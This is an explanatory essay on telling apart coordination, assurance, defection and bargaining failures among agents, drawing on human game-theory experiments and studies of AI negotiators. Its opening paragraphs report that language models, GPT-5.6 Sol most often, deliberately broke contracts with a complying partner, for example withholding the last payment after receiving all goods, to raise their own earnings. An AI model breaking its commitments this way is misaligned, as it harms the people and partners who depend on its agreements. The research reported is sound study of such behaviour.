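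Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated with each other and with copies of themselves, and reached agreement in 159 of 162 cases. That rate overstates how well they cooperated, because only about 85 percent of the contracts would have left both sides better off than no deal, even if both had complied. The models did worst where prices and deliveries were most uncertain. The same negotiations might also have been harder with an enforceable contract, since in Fearon's model terms are worth fighting over only if they will hold.

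To measure compliance, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts of their own and paired each model with scripted partners, including one that kept to the contract until the model broke it. The models broke the contract with this partner without provocation in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, 90 percent, when it played the customer. It typically received all the goods and then withheld the last payment, when the supplier had nothing left to withhold in return. It averaged 366 in money and goods, compared with 344 for a scripted customer that complied.

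Sajja and colleagues tested whether the contracts were too hard to keep by varying the chance that a competent supplier could meet all the terms, from 55 to 95 percent. Defection stayed about the same across that range, and clauses that allowed late or substitute deliveries made no clear difference either. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, a language model classed 94 percent of customers' breaches as deliberate but only 56 percent of suppliers'. Customers only have to pay on time, while suppliers have to buy ingredients at changing prices and allow for spoilage. Defection is therefore a convincing diagnosis for the customers, but it probably explains only some of the suppliers' breaches.

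Sajja and colleagues then added instructions against defection. In one, they told the model to "avoid unilaterally violating the contract" and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. In another, they warned the model that it might lose future business with the same partner if it breached the contract. With these additions, defection fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. Advice to plan ahead had no significant effect by itself, so better planning is unlikely to explain the drop.

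Such a prohibition differs from enforcement because it attaches no penalty to a breach and leaves every payoff unchanged. The warning about future business described a consequence that did not exist in the game. The instructions changed the model's aim, which the original prompt had given as maximising its own utility. Their success shows that the models were mostly able to comply. It also fits a diagnosis of defection, because the models had evidently been making money from their breaches. With both instructions in place, the customers' earnings fell towards those of the scripted complier, and the suppliers' earnings fell well below that level.

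A direct test of enforcement would keep the original prompt but make it unprofitable to withhold the last payment. For instance, the customer could deposit that payment before the last delivery, and software could release it to the supplier when the goods arrived. Customers that had withheld the payment only because it was profitable should then complete the contract without being told to be honest.

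## When communication and enforcement both help: separating fear, temptation and promise-keeping

According to the earlier table of predictions, a failure that responds to both talk and enforcement should be an assurance problem such as the Stag Hunt. Talk should not help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in experiments with people it regularly does. An experimenter who relied on this prediction would therefore often mistake defection for a coordination failure.

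### Talk among people who gain by defecting

Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that discussion raised the cooperation rate by more than 40 percentage points. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 effect sizes and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. Face-to-face discussion had a bigger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46), and communication helped more in larger groups.

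The hope of future cooperation cannot explain all of this, because talk also helps people who choose only once. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977) gave groups a single decision in which defecting always paid more. Cooperation was 31 percent without communication and 72 percent when the players could first discuss it.

Bare statements of intent seem to do much less. Sell and Wilson (1990) had groups of six play a repeated public goods game, and varied whether players could announce their next contribution and whether they saw what the others had contributed before. Contributions averaged 60 percent of the maximum with neither, 46 percent with information alone, 34 percent with announcements alone and 59 percent with both. When players could not check announcements, what they announced was almost unrelated to what they gave (a correlation of 0.10). So conversation must help people cooperate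 in some way that announcing an unverified number doesn't.

### What a promise does to the payoffs

In the running dilemma, a lone defector gets 10, two cooperators get 6 each, two defectors get 2 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose an agent dislikes taking advantage of a cooperator as much as it would dislike losing 5 points. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth only 5 to it, less than the 6 from mutual cooperation. As Heckathorn (1996) points out, reversing the order of the two most valued payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma gives an assurance game. The agent now does best to cooperate if it thinks its partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. It needs only reassurance that its partner will cooperate, although the experimenter's payoff table still shows a Prisoner's Dilemma.

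Another agent might be happy to exploit its partner but dislike breaking its word, again by the equivalent of 5 points. Without communication, it defects. Once it has promised to cooperate, defecting is worth 5 against a cooperator and −3 against a defector, while keeping the promise is worth 6 and 0, so cooperating is dominant. The promise works like a self-imposed fine of 5. If the agent disliked breaking its word by only 3 points, promising would turn the dilemma into Snowdrift, as a fine of 3 did.

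Both agents cooperate after talking, but before that, one doubted its partner would cooperate and the other was tempted to defect. Replacing the conversation with reliable forecasts of each other's choices would help the first agent, which needed reassurance, but not the second, which needed to give its word.

### Experiments on promises and group feeling

One way to separate the two mechanisms is to study a player who has nothing to fear from a partner. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had player A decide whether to enter a partnership with player B. If A stayed out, each got $5. If A entered, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A a five-in-six chance of $12. B's choice counted only if A had entered, so B could not be exploited and needed no reassurance. When B could first send A a message, the share of Bs who chose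 to roll still rose from 44 to 67 percent, and the share of As who entered rose from 56 to 74 percent.

Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the change in B's behaviour to guilt aversion, a dislike of falling short of what somebody else expects. A promise raises A's expectations, and B, knowing this, would feel worse about keeping the $14. But people may also value keeping their word for its own sake. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these motives by giving some players a new partner after the messages. The new partner had received a promise from somebody else and so expected as much as the old one. Players were more likely to honour their own promises than those another player had made, although they thought their partners' expectations were equally high. Guilt aversion alone would not produce that difference. Either motive makes defection less attractive to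 the person who made the promise, so neither fits the diagnosis of a coordination failure.

Discussion might also work without promises, by making strangers feel that they belong together. Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes (1988) tested this by changing who received the money. Some people could give to members of their own group and others to a group in another room, with the same payoff structure. Without discussion, 37.5 percent gave to their own group and 19.6 percent to the other group. After a discussion within their own group, the figures were 78.6 and 30.4 percent. Discussion added 41 percentage points when the speakers' own group benefited but only 11 when outsiders did, which is hard to explain if discussion just makes people more generous in general.

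Either group loyalty or promise-keeping could explain this result, because people may have made their promises to the same group they talked with. Orbell, Dawes and van de Kragt (1990) found evidence for promise-keeping in a later analysis of groups of 14. People appeared to treat a promise as binding only if everyone in the group had made one, like a contract that takes effect only when everyone signs. Everyone promised in about half of the groups. It is less obvious why loyalty should depend on the last person's promise, though unanimous groups may also have been friendlier from the start.

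*Encouraging cooperation* describes a cleaner way to separate promise-keeping from other effects of communication. Participants discussed something unrelated before a Prisoner's Dilemma, so they could not make promises about it. Assigning people to groups had a relatively weak effect on its own, but discussing an unrelated coordination task with real consequences increased cooperation, apparently because it brought cooperative norms to mind. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, also argues that social norms explain the effect of communication better than group identity does. If so, a conversation can increase cooperation even if it includes no promises and no information about what the partner will do.

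### Repetition and the chance of another round

Talk can also help purely self-interested agents if they expect to meet again, because repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Let T, R and P be, as before, the payoffs of a lone defector, of mutual cooperation and of mutual defection, and let δ be the probability of another round. Two conditional cooperators, who defect for good once the other has defected, each expect a total of R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects against such a partner gets T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Neither gains by defecting if

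δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running dilemma this is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 50%. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium too. The table shows how confident an agent must be that its partner is a conditional cooperator before cooperating is the better choice.

| Chance of another round | Required belief that the partner cooperates conditionally |
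|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | Cooperating is never better |
| 0.55 | 69 percent |
| 0.60 | 50 percent |
| 0.75 | 20 percent |
| 0.90 | 6 percent |

Reassurance should matter most when the chance of another round is slightly above 0.5, where even a fairly trusting agent may hold back. At 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth so much that only an extremely pessimistic agent would hold back. An experimenter can compare talk with silence at several continuation probabilities. If talk helps mainly just above 0.5 and does nothing below it, the agents probably lacked assurance in the repeated game. If talk helps as much in a single round, something other than the prospect of future rounds must explain the effect, such as promise-keeping.

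This test assumes that agents respond to the chance of another round, which the language models in *CoopEval* did not clearly do. The formula also assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If self-interested agents know the final round, they have no later rounds to gain from by cooperating in it, which also weakens their reason to cooperate in the round before.

Repeating a game can also make one defector look like several. Kurzban and colleagues (2001) consider players who dislike giving more than the group average and cut back when they notice they have done so. Suppose four players start by contributing 20, 15, 10 and 0 tokens, and after each round everyone who gave more than the average lowers their contribution to match it. By the fourth round, the first three contribute about 6 tokens each, and their contributions keep falling towards zero. An experimenter who looked only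 at the late rounds would see four free-riders, although three of the players cut back only to avoid being taken advantage of.

### Removing fear or greed from a threshold game

The two gains from defecting that determined the size of an effective fine also correspond to two motives. If its partner defects, an agent saves P − S by defecting too, a motive psychologists call fear. If its partner cooperates, the agent gains T − R by defecting, a motive they call greed. *Cooperation in PD Games* compared four one-shot dilemmas and found that normalised measures of both gains were important predictors of people's choices. Earlier success at coordinating with others also made people more cooperative, especially if they had repeatedly played with the same partner.

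Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, went further by removing one motive at a time, which makes their experiment the closest human model for adding single remedies. Each member of a group of seven strangers received a promissory note for $5 and decided once, in secret, whether to keep it or give it to the group. If enough members gave (three in some groups, five in others), everybody received a $10 bonus, including those who had kept their notes. A giver therefore ended with $10 if the group succeeded and nothing if it failed, while a keeper ended with $15 if it succeeded and $5 if it failed.

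The money-back guarantee returned givers' $5 if the group failed, so they could not waste a contribution. The fair-share rule left keepers with $10 instead of $15 if the group succeeded, so they gained nothing by free-riding. The next table shows how much a player gains or loses by giving instead of keeping when the group needs five givers.

| Rule | Fewer than four others give | Exactly four others give | Five or more others give |
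|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Money-back guarantee | $0 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Fair share | −$5 | +$5 | $0 |

The fair-share rule had a much larger effect than the guarantee. The figures below are the percentages of players who gave. The averages come from *Selfishness examined* (Caporael, Dawes and colleagues, 1989), a later account by some of the same researchers. They cover 25 groups under the standard rule, 19 with the guarantee and 25 with fair share.

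| Version | Standard | Money-back guarantee | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three givers needed | 51 | 61 | 86 |
| Five givers needed | 64 | 65 | 93 |
| Five needed, players also stated beliefs | 26 | 43 | 77 |
| Average over all groups | 51 | 58 | 87 |

Dawes and colleagues found that the guarantee was no more successful than the standard rule, and Caporael and colleagues report the conclusion that greed was the main motive for keeping the money. The giving rates understate how much fair share helped in the version with belief questions. If givers had been spread randomly across groups, under 2 percent of groups would have had five or more givers at a giving rate of 26 percent, about 13 percent of groups at a rate of 43 percent, and about 80 percent of groups at a rate of 77 percent.

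The weak result for the guarantee doesn't prove that people were unafraid. With the guarantee, a self-interested player should give only if its contribution is more likely to be decisive than redundant. Confidence that others will give makes redundancy seem more likely, so the guarantee discourages giving when people expect it to work. Dawes and colleagues had predicted this problem. Under the fair-share rule, a player should give if its contribution is more likely to be decisive than futile, so confidence in the others encourages giving by making futility seem less likely.

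### Does fair share also remove fear?

A player who learns that nobody can profit by free-riding will expect more of the others to give, and so will worry less about wasting $5. The fair-share rule might therefore have worked by reducing fear, in which case we would learn little about greed from the experiment. Players' stated beliefs in the last version support the first part of this objection, that the rule makes players expect more giving. On average, they put the chance that too few others would give at 0.47 under the standard rule and 0.27 with fair share.

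But the guarantee also reduced the estimate to 0.27, and it refunded the money if the group failed. With the guarantee, 15 of 35 players gave, compared with 27 of 35 with fair share. Reduced fear of a wasted contribution cannot explain that difference, because the guarantee should have reduced that fear at least as much as fair share did.

Another kind of fear might explain it, the fear that others will free-ride on one's contribution, which Kurzban and colleagues distinguish from the wish not to waste resources. The guarantee protects a giver only if the group fails. If the group succeeds, the giver still ends with $10 while a keeper gets $15. Fair share removes that inequality as well as the player's own temptation, so it would also persuade people who don't want to free-ride but hate paying when others don't. To separate these motives, an experimenter could tell one player that the fair-share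 rule applies to everyone else but not to it. If the exempt player gives, it had been worried about the others free-riding. If it keeps its note, its own gain is the more likely reason.

Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, disagreed that greed alone mattered. They had 12 groups of five play three versions of a threshold game over many trials, and found that fear of losing a contribution also held people back. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker likewise found that refunds significantly increased contributions in a repeated threshold game. Repetition may explain the disagreement, since people who have already lost contributions to a failed effort have more reason to value a refund than people who decide only once. If so, greed alone would hold players back in the first round, but both greed and fear would hold the same players back later.

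More fundamentally, the standard game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. If exactly four others give in a game that needs five, a selfish player earns $10 by giving and $5 by keeping, so keeping is not dominant. Any set of exactly five givers is an equilibrium, and each player would prefer to be one of the two who keep their notes and get $15. As Caporael and colleagues recount, van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) let 12 groups discuss such a game before choosing. All 12 used the time to decide who would give, most often by lottery. Everyone they chose then gave, and every group received the bonus.

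In ten of those groups, the players chose only as many givers as they needed. A chosen player who kept the note expected to lose the bonus, so talk removed the temptation to free-ride without any penalty or need for promise-keeping. The groups without discussion may have failed partly because nobody knew who should give. Fair share would have helped with that too, because players have less reason to care who gives when free-riders get no more than givers.

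### Playing once and in private

To test whether cooperation depends on future rewards, an experimenter has to rule those rewards out. Caporael and colleagues tried to do this by separating friends and relatives, allowing only one decision, keeping it secret from the other players, and paying people one at a time so that nobody could reward or punish anybody afterwards. Players also had to pass a short quiz on the payoffs, which partly addressed the competence problem.

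If cooperation disappears under these conditions, the agents had probably been protecting their reputations or hoping for something in return. If talk still raises cooperation, as it did for Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, the experimenter can rule out the repeated-game explanation and look at promises, guilt and norms. It is safer to hide choices from the experimenter as well, because people may behave generously when they know the experimenter can see what they choose. Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith (1992) found that people dividing money behaved much more selfishly when not even the experimenter could tell who had chosen what.

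The instructions can spoil even a careful experiment. Caporael and colleagues complain that experimenters usually told people to earn as many points as they could, which forces a cooperative person to choose between helping the other player and obeying the experimenter. The prompts in several of the language-model experiments had the same problem. If an agent defects because it is following instructions, we learn little about what it would do without them.

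### Asking agents what they expect

If doubt causes defection, agents that defect should expect less cooperation than agents that cooperate do. The belief questions in the threshold game allow this comparison. The table gives the average probability players assigned to the possibility that their own contribution would be futile.

| Rule | Players who gave | Players who kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.24 | 0.55 |
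| Money-back guarantee | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Fair share | 0.20 | 0.51 |

These figures fit the motive that each remedy was supposed to leave in place. The 20 players who kept their notes despite the guarantee had no loss to fear and were hardly more pessimistic than those who gave, so temptation is the natural explanation. The 8 who kept their notes under fair share had nothing to gain from free-riding, but thought the group was more likely than not to fall short. They seem to have acted out of fear, though 8 people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

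Choices can also influence beliefs, since people who have decided to keep their money may persuade themselves that the others will do the same. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee asked both players and observers to predict what a group would do. The players' predictions varied more than the observers', which suggests that the players' own decisions had influenced their predictions. In the threshold game, players could have used pessimism to excuse greed under the standard rule, but not with the guarantee, because failure would have cost them nothing. It would help to ask agents what they expect before they know their payoffs, or to pay them for accurate predictions.

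Asking people about their beliefs may also change how they behave. Under the standard rule with five givers needed, 64 percent gave in the version without belief questions and 26 percent in the version with them. The participants may have differed, but thinking about whether a contribution would be decisive could also have made people calculate when they would otherwise have just helped. A study therefore needs an arm without belief questions to test whether asking them affects behaviour.

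Finally, some cooperators do not behave as any of these theories assume. Under the standard rule, giving is in a player's own interest only if the player thinks its contribution has a probability above one half of being decisive. Virtually no givers in any version thought the probability was that high, and 67 percent thought their contribution would be redundant. Treating them as self-interested and fearful would therefore not explain why the baseline was so high.

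### Letting one agent see the other's choice

An agent's beliefs about its partner are easier to control than to measure. A sequential Prisoner's Dilemma controls them by having one agent choose first and letting its partner see the choice before responding. A second mover that defects after seeing cooperation was tempted, since it had no reason to doubt its partner. If it cooperates after seeing cooperation but defects when both choose at once, doubt is a good explanation for the defection. The first mover's choice is less informative, because even a selfish agent may cooperate if it hopes for cooperation in return.

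Some people fail this test. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking Through Uncertainty*, found that 37 percent of people cooperated in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when they did not know the other's choice. Cooperation fell to 16 percent when they knew the other had cooperated, and to 3 percent when they knew the other had defected. Some people may have cooperated in the hope that the other would too, and stopped once their choice could no longer be part of a joint effort.

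Public goods experiments usually collect a whole plan from each player instead. In a method that Fischbacher and colleagues introduced, players state in advance how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, extended this to games with different financial incentives and identified about a quarter of participants as "strong" conditional cooperators. For these people, the game is closer to an assurance problem than it would be judging by its payoffs alone, so reassurance should help them. But Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) found that most people whom the method classes as conditional cooperators could not correctly answer questions about the incentives. Some may match the others' contributions because they wrongly think that doing so earns them more money.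 This is a competence failure, and a better explanation of the rules would help.

If an agent understands the rules and plays only once, separate experimental arms can distinguish doubt, temptation and promise-keeping. The predictions below assume that a promise-keeper would rather keep its word than gain by defecting.

| What changes | Agent that only doubts its partner | Tempted agent that doesn't mind breaking promises | Tempted agent that keeps promises |
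|---|---|---|---|
| It sees that its partner has cooperated | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| It receives a promise but cannot send one | Cooperates if it believes the promise | Defects | Defects |
| It sends a promise but receives none | May still hold back | Defects | Cooperates |
| It learns that a large fine binds only its partner | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The third row separates promise-keeping from doubt most clearly, because an agent that cooperates only after making a promise wasn't waiting for information about its partner. For the second row, the experimenter also has to check that the agent believed what it heard, since Aumann's objection gives it a reason not to. A fine on the partner avoids that problem because it makes the partner's cooperation predictable without the agent having to trust anyone's word.

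Unlike the fine, seeing a partner cooperate can make a second mover want to return the kindness, even if it would have exploited a partner whom it merely expected to cooperate. To check for this, the experimenter can let a coin flip decide the first move and tell the second mover so. An agent that cooperates just as often when the coin chose cooperation was probably held back by doubt about its partner, while one that cooperates only when the partner chose to was moved by gratitude or a norm of fairness.

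In threshold games, seeing earlier choices can also settle who should contribute. In *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, Erev and Rapoport (1990) had groups of five play a game that needed three contributors. Players chose either all at once or one after another with full information about earlier choices. The proportion who contributed was similar, at 42.9 percent when they chose at once and 45.3 percent in sequence. But groups reached the threshold only 14 percent of the time when choosing at once, compared with 66.7 percent in sequence, because later players could see whether the group still needed their contributions.

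The order of play also gave the early players an advantage. If everybody is selfish and reasons correctly, the first two keep their money and the last three have to contribute, since each of them can see that the group will fail without their contribution. The sequence therefore decided who would bear the cost as well as giving players information, so the improvement alone doesn't show that they had only lacked information.

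## Imposing a division of the gains to test for a bargaining failure

Agents that trust each other and have no wish to cheat can still fail to cooperate because they want different deals. The two farmers who quarrelled over the route would each have dug half of either channel, and only needed to agree on which one. To test for this kind of failure, an experimenter imposes a division of the gains, leaves the rest of the task unchanged, and checks whether the agents reach a better outcome. It is hard to change only the division, because it can also give agents information about what to do or remove their reason to cheat.

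### How often two agents match by chance

In the Battle of the Sexes used so far, agents 1 and 2 get 10 and 7 respectively if both choose A, 7 and 10 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Suppose agent 2 chooses A with probability q. Agent 1 then expects 10q from choosing A and 7(1 − q) from choosing B, so it is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires q = 7/17. By symmetry, each agent in the mixed equilibrium picks its own favourite with probability 10/17 and its partner's with probability 7/17.

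The agents match with probability 2 × (10/17) × (7/17) = 140/289, or 48.4 percent, and each has an expected payoff of 10 × 7/17 ≈ 4.12. Both insist on their own favourite 34.6 percent of the time, and both give way 17.0 percent of the time, which accounts for about a third of the mismatches.

A coin flip that both agents see and follow raises each agent's expected payoff to 8.5, which is the ceiling, so it closes the whole gap. Telling both agents to choose A would also close the gap, but agent 1 would always get the larger share.

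### One speaker or two

Cheap talk lets agents try to agree on a division themselves, but they may also disagree during the talk. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had people play the game once, either in silence, after one player announced an intended action, or after both players announced one simultaneously. The table compares their results, as Crawford (1998) reports them in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, with the Stag Hunt results described earlier. The figures are percentages of pairs.

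| Messages | Battle of the Sexes: pair matched | Stag Hunt: both chose stag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 0 |
| One player announces | 95 | 53 |
| Both players announce | 55 | 91 |

Whether one-way or two-way announcements work better depends on the game. In the Stag Hunt, announcements from both players reassure each of them, but in the Battle of the Sexes, two players who each announce their own favourite still haven't settled on an outcome. Three rounds of simultaneous announcements raised the coordination rate only from 55 to 63 percent. An experimenter can therefore learn a good deal about whether doubt or a dispute is holding agents back by testing both kinds of announcement before imposing any division.

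One-way talk closed about 92 percent of the gap between 41 percent and perfect matching, but on its own this result would be misleadingly strong evidence of a coordination failure. According to Crawford, the pairs almost always ended up at the speaker's favourite outcome, so by deciding who could speak, the experimenters had in effect decided who got more.

Farrell's model explains why further rounds of two-way talk help so little. Each agent has some reason to hold out in every round, because the other may give way in the next. With payoffs of 10 and 7, the predicted match rate rises from 71 percent after one round to 80 percent after two and 82 percent after three, and never exceeds 82.4 percent. Crawford considers the observed rates very close to what Farrell's approach predicts for that experiment.

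Players also do better with a single speaker in a harder version of the game, in which each player privately knows its own type. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, found that people reported their types truthfully about 80 percent of the time whether one or both could speak, but earned more when only one could.

Even a difference between the players that has nothing to do with talk can settle who gives way. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993), one of the two players could take a guaranteed payoff instead of playing. This option changed how people played, partly because it made the two players different and so made one equilibrium stand out. An experimenter who gives one agent the first turn, a job title or the option not to play may therefore have imposed a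 division unintentionally.

### Recommended, random and binding divisions

An experimenter can recommend a division that the agents are free to ignore, choose between divisions by a public random draw, or make a division binding. A binding division can fix the agents' actions, or it can fix only their shares and let them act as they like. These versions have very different effects in the four basic games.

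| Version | Pure coordination | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended actions | Works | Works | No effect | Works |
| Binding actions | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Binding equal shares, free actions | No effect | Helps: an agent needs to be 15 percent sure of its partner instead of 30 | Works | Almost no effect: matches rise from 48.4 to 50 percent |

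As the second row shows, a binding division cannot by itself identify why the agents failed to cooperate. If the experimenter makes both agents choose A and pays them 10 and 7, neither agent has to guess what the other will do, resist a temptation or agree on terms, so they would succeed whatever had stopped them before.

The first row qualifies the earlier prediction that recommending a division has no effect in pure coordination or the Stag Hunt. The prediction holds only when the recommendation specifies only shares, such as "split the gains equally". Most practical recommendations also name actions, and naming an action is enough to coordinate agents that have nothing to dispute.

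Fixing only each agent's share of the gains can hide a bargaining failure. If the experimenter pools the winnings in the Battle of the Sexes and pays each agent half, both matches are worth 8.5 to each agent, so neither agent prefers one to the other. But they still have to choose the same one, and two agents choosing at random will do so only half the time. An experimenter who saw no improvement might conclude that the agents had never disagreed over the terms, although the game is the textbook case of such a disagreement.

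Letting the agents talk in both arms would expose the mistake. With pooled winnings, agents should match 75, 87.5 and 94 percent of the time after one, two and three rounds of simultaneous announcements, compared with 71, 80 and 82 percent under the original payoffs. Agents in both arms have the same opportunities to talk, so the widening difference comes from the conflict over who gets more.

A public draw doesn't change the payoffs, and it treats both agents equally in advance. *Coordination via correlation* (2016) describes an experiment on whether people can learn to use one in the Battle of the Sexes. Some messages named actions, while others had no prior meaning. With a meaningless signal, such as a red or blue light, the players must work out which colour stands for which action. If the colours are equally likely, neither player has a reason to prefer one code to the other, so the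 light turns their dispute into a pure coordination problem.

### When people follow a recommendation

A recommendation can work only if each agent wants to follow it when expecting the others to do the same, so success is good evidence that temptation was not the main obstacle. Failure is also informative if the agents understood the recommendation.

In *Credible assignments in coordination games*, Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) tested how far players who could not talk to each other would follow a nonbinding public suggestion. In a game with three equally good equilibria, players coordinated 98 percent of the time when a suggestion named one of the three and 40 percent of the time without a suggestion. Suggestions of inefficient equilibria produced coordination only 17 to 25 percent of the time, and suggestions of an "unfair" equilibrium 16 percent, according to Crawford.

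The 98 percent figure has limited relevance to bargaining because those three equilibria treated the players alike and were equally good for all of them. The players had nothing to dispute and only needed to know which one to choose. The low rates are more useful because they show that people did not simply do as they were told, so the success of a recommended division depends at least partly on its terms.

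A recommendation can also cure an assurance problem. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* reports that most people in a game like the Stag Hunt failed to reach the better equilibrium on their own, but most always reached it when somebody recommended it. A recommendation that works is therefore consistent with both a coordination failure and a bargaining failure. The messages from an earlier talk arm can help separate the two. A bargaining failure is the likelier cause if the agents exchanged clashing proposals and then accepted a recommended one, but not if they never proposed anything or talk alone got them to cooperate.

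Recommendations should work less well where people gain by free-riding. In *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games*, Seely, Van Huyck and Battalio (2005) gave groups non-binding assignments in a repeated public goods game. They called an assignment credible only if the participants followed it. Credibility was hard to achieve, though as the title indicates, assignments could still raise efficiency. The assignments may have helped only because the game was repeated, since repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium that people only need to agree on.

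### A difference of one dollar

A very small inequality in payoffs can turn an easy coordination game into a hard one. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, studied games in which one option has a more prominent name than the other. When a match on either of two Chicago skyscrapers paid both players $100, 90 percent of people chose the Sears Tower, so two random players would have matched 82 percent of the time. When a match paid one player $100 and the other $101, only 60 percent chose it. If both sides chose it at that rate, they would match 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they chose at random.

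The unequal prizes probably drew people's attention away from the names. Surely nobody gave up $100 to protest a stranger's extra dollar. A player who compares the prizes may go for the $101, or may expect the partner to go for it and give way, and two players who reason to different depths can easily make different choices. This is a coordination failure caused by inequality, although the game has the structure of a bargaining problem. Recommending either match should fix it, because both are worth nearly the same to each player.

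Raising the stakes is another way to tell equal games from unequal ones. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that people coordinated on the prominent option more often as the prizes grew, but only when both players got the same prize. In unequal games, larger prizes made no difference, and the coordination rate stayed close to that of the mixed equilibrium. Experimenters should therefore not assume that agents will try harder to match when more money is at stake.

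Small differences in what each agent gains also matter in tasks without a payoff table. In the skyscraper game, a difference of one percent was enough to undo most of the benefit of an obvious choice. If two software agents could follow either of two designs and one design leaves slightly more work to the first agent, an experimenter might dismiss the difference and misclassify the task as pure coordination.

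### Agents with different ideas of fairness

A coin toss is an easy answer in the Battle of the Sexes because the game is symmetric. Any impartial rule, meaning one whose result doesn't depend on which agent gets which payoff, selects it. Stastny and colleagues focus on unequal games, where reasonable rules give different answers. In their lopsided Battle of the Sexes, a utilitarian rule, which adds up the payoffs, selects the match that gives the agents 4 and 1 over the one that gives them 2 each, by 5 to 4. An egalitarian rule, which looks at the worse-off agent, selects the equal match, by 2 to 1. Tossing a coin between the two matches gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs, a standard that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining.

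Suppose two companies each train an agent to be fair, one by the utilitarian rule and the other by the egalitarian rule. Neither agent is selfish, but if each sticks to its rule, they will choose different options and get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

To test the argument, they trained learning agents separately and then paired them in four games. One of their algorithms learns to cooperate in whatever way maximises a given welfare function, which is a formula for ranking joint outcomes, and punishes a partner that departs from it. Let w be a welfare function, π the pair's behaviour and d the outcome when cooperation fails. The pair's score is the largest value, over all the welfare functions used in the experiment, of

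(w(π) − w(d)) / (max w − w(d)).

A pair scores 1 if it does as well as possible by any one of these standards. In the lopsided game, agents that always match on the same option score 1, whichever option it is, and agents that never match score 0.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a welfare function, and much worse if they didn't. A shared welfare function works as a recommended division, because it gives both agents the same outcome to aim for without changing any payoffs. The large loss without one is therefore good evidence that the agents' principles clashed. The small loss that remained when they shared one must have some other cause, perhaps that agents trained apart had learned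 slightly different habits.

An experimenter reading a log of the play could easily have concluded that the problem was defection rather than a bargaining failure. In the bargaining version of the coin game, the algorithm classed some of its partner's moves as defections and punished them, although the partner was following an impartial rule of its own. An experimenter who saw the taken coins and the punishments might add harsher penalties, which the agents could then use against each other.

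Stastny and colleagues' own remedy was to make agents more flexible by giving each one a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single function. If its partner seemed to be following a different function from that set, the agent picked again. It punished only behavior that was inconsistent with every function in its set. In the lopsided game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

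However, flexible agents can be exploited. An agent that accepts both the utilitarian and the egalitarian rule will follow the egalitarian one if that is all its partner accepts. Suppose two flexible agents settle on each rule half the time, so that agent 1 averages 3 and agent 2 averages 1.5. If only agent 1 is stubborn, the payoffs are 4 and 1, and if only agent 2 is stubborn, they are 2 each. If both are stubborn, they get nothing. Each developer then does best by building a stubborn agent if the other builds a flexible one, and a flexible agent if the other builds a stubborn one. This is Chicken again, so the bargaining problem has moved from the agents to their developers.

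### Trying several divisions

Recommending a single division shows only whether the agents accept those terms. Recommending several, each to different groups, can show what kind of disagreement they had. In the symmetric Battle of the Sexes, the experimenter need only recommend A to half the groups and B to the rest. If both recommendations work equally well, the agents lacked only a way to choose between the two outcomes.

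Games with unequal fallbacks allow a finer test. Suppose two agents can share 20 points if they agree on a split, but agent 1 falls back to 8 and agent 2 to 2 if they don't. One fair rule is to split the total equally, 10 and 10. Another is to split the 10-point gain from agreeing equally, so that each gets 5 more than its fallback, for shares of 13 and 7. In the table, we assume that an agent with a rule refuses anything less than its rule would give it.

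| Recommended shares (agent 1, agent 2) | No rule, only need a way to choose | Both want equal totals | Both want equal gains | Agent 1 wants equal gains, agent 2 equal totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 14 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 10, 10 | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 13, 7 | Works | Fails | Works | Fails |
| 17, 3 | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Agents with no rule for dividing the gains accept any split that beats their fallbacks. They refuse only the first split, which leaves agent 1 worse off than no deal would. Similarly, the stronger player on CT-Bench's unequal boards had little reason to trade on equal terms. If the agents accept only one of the middle splits, they share an idea of fairness but perhaps couldn't express it or trust that the other held it too.

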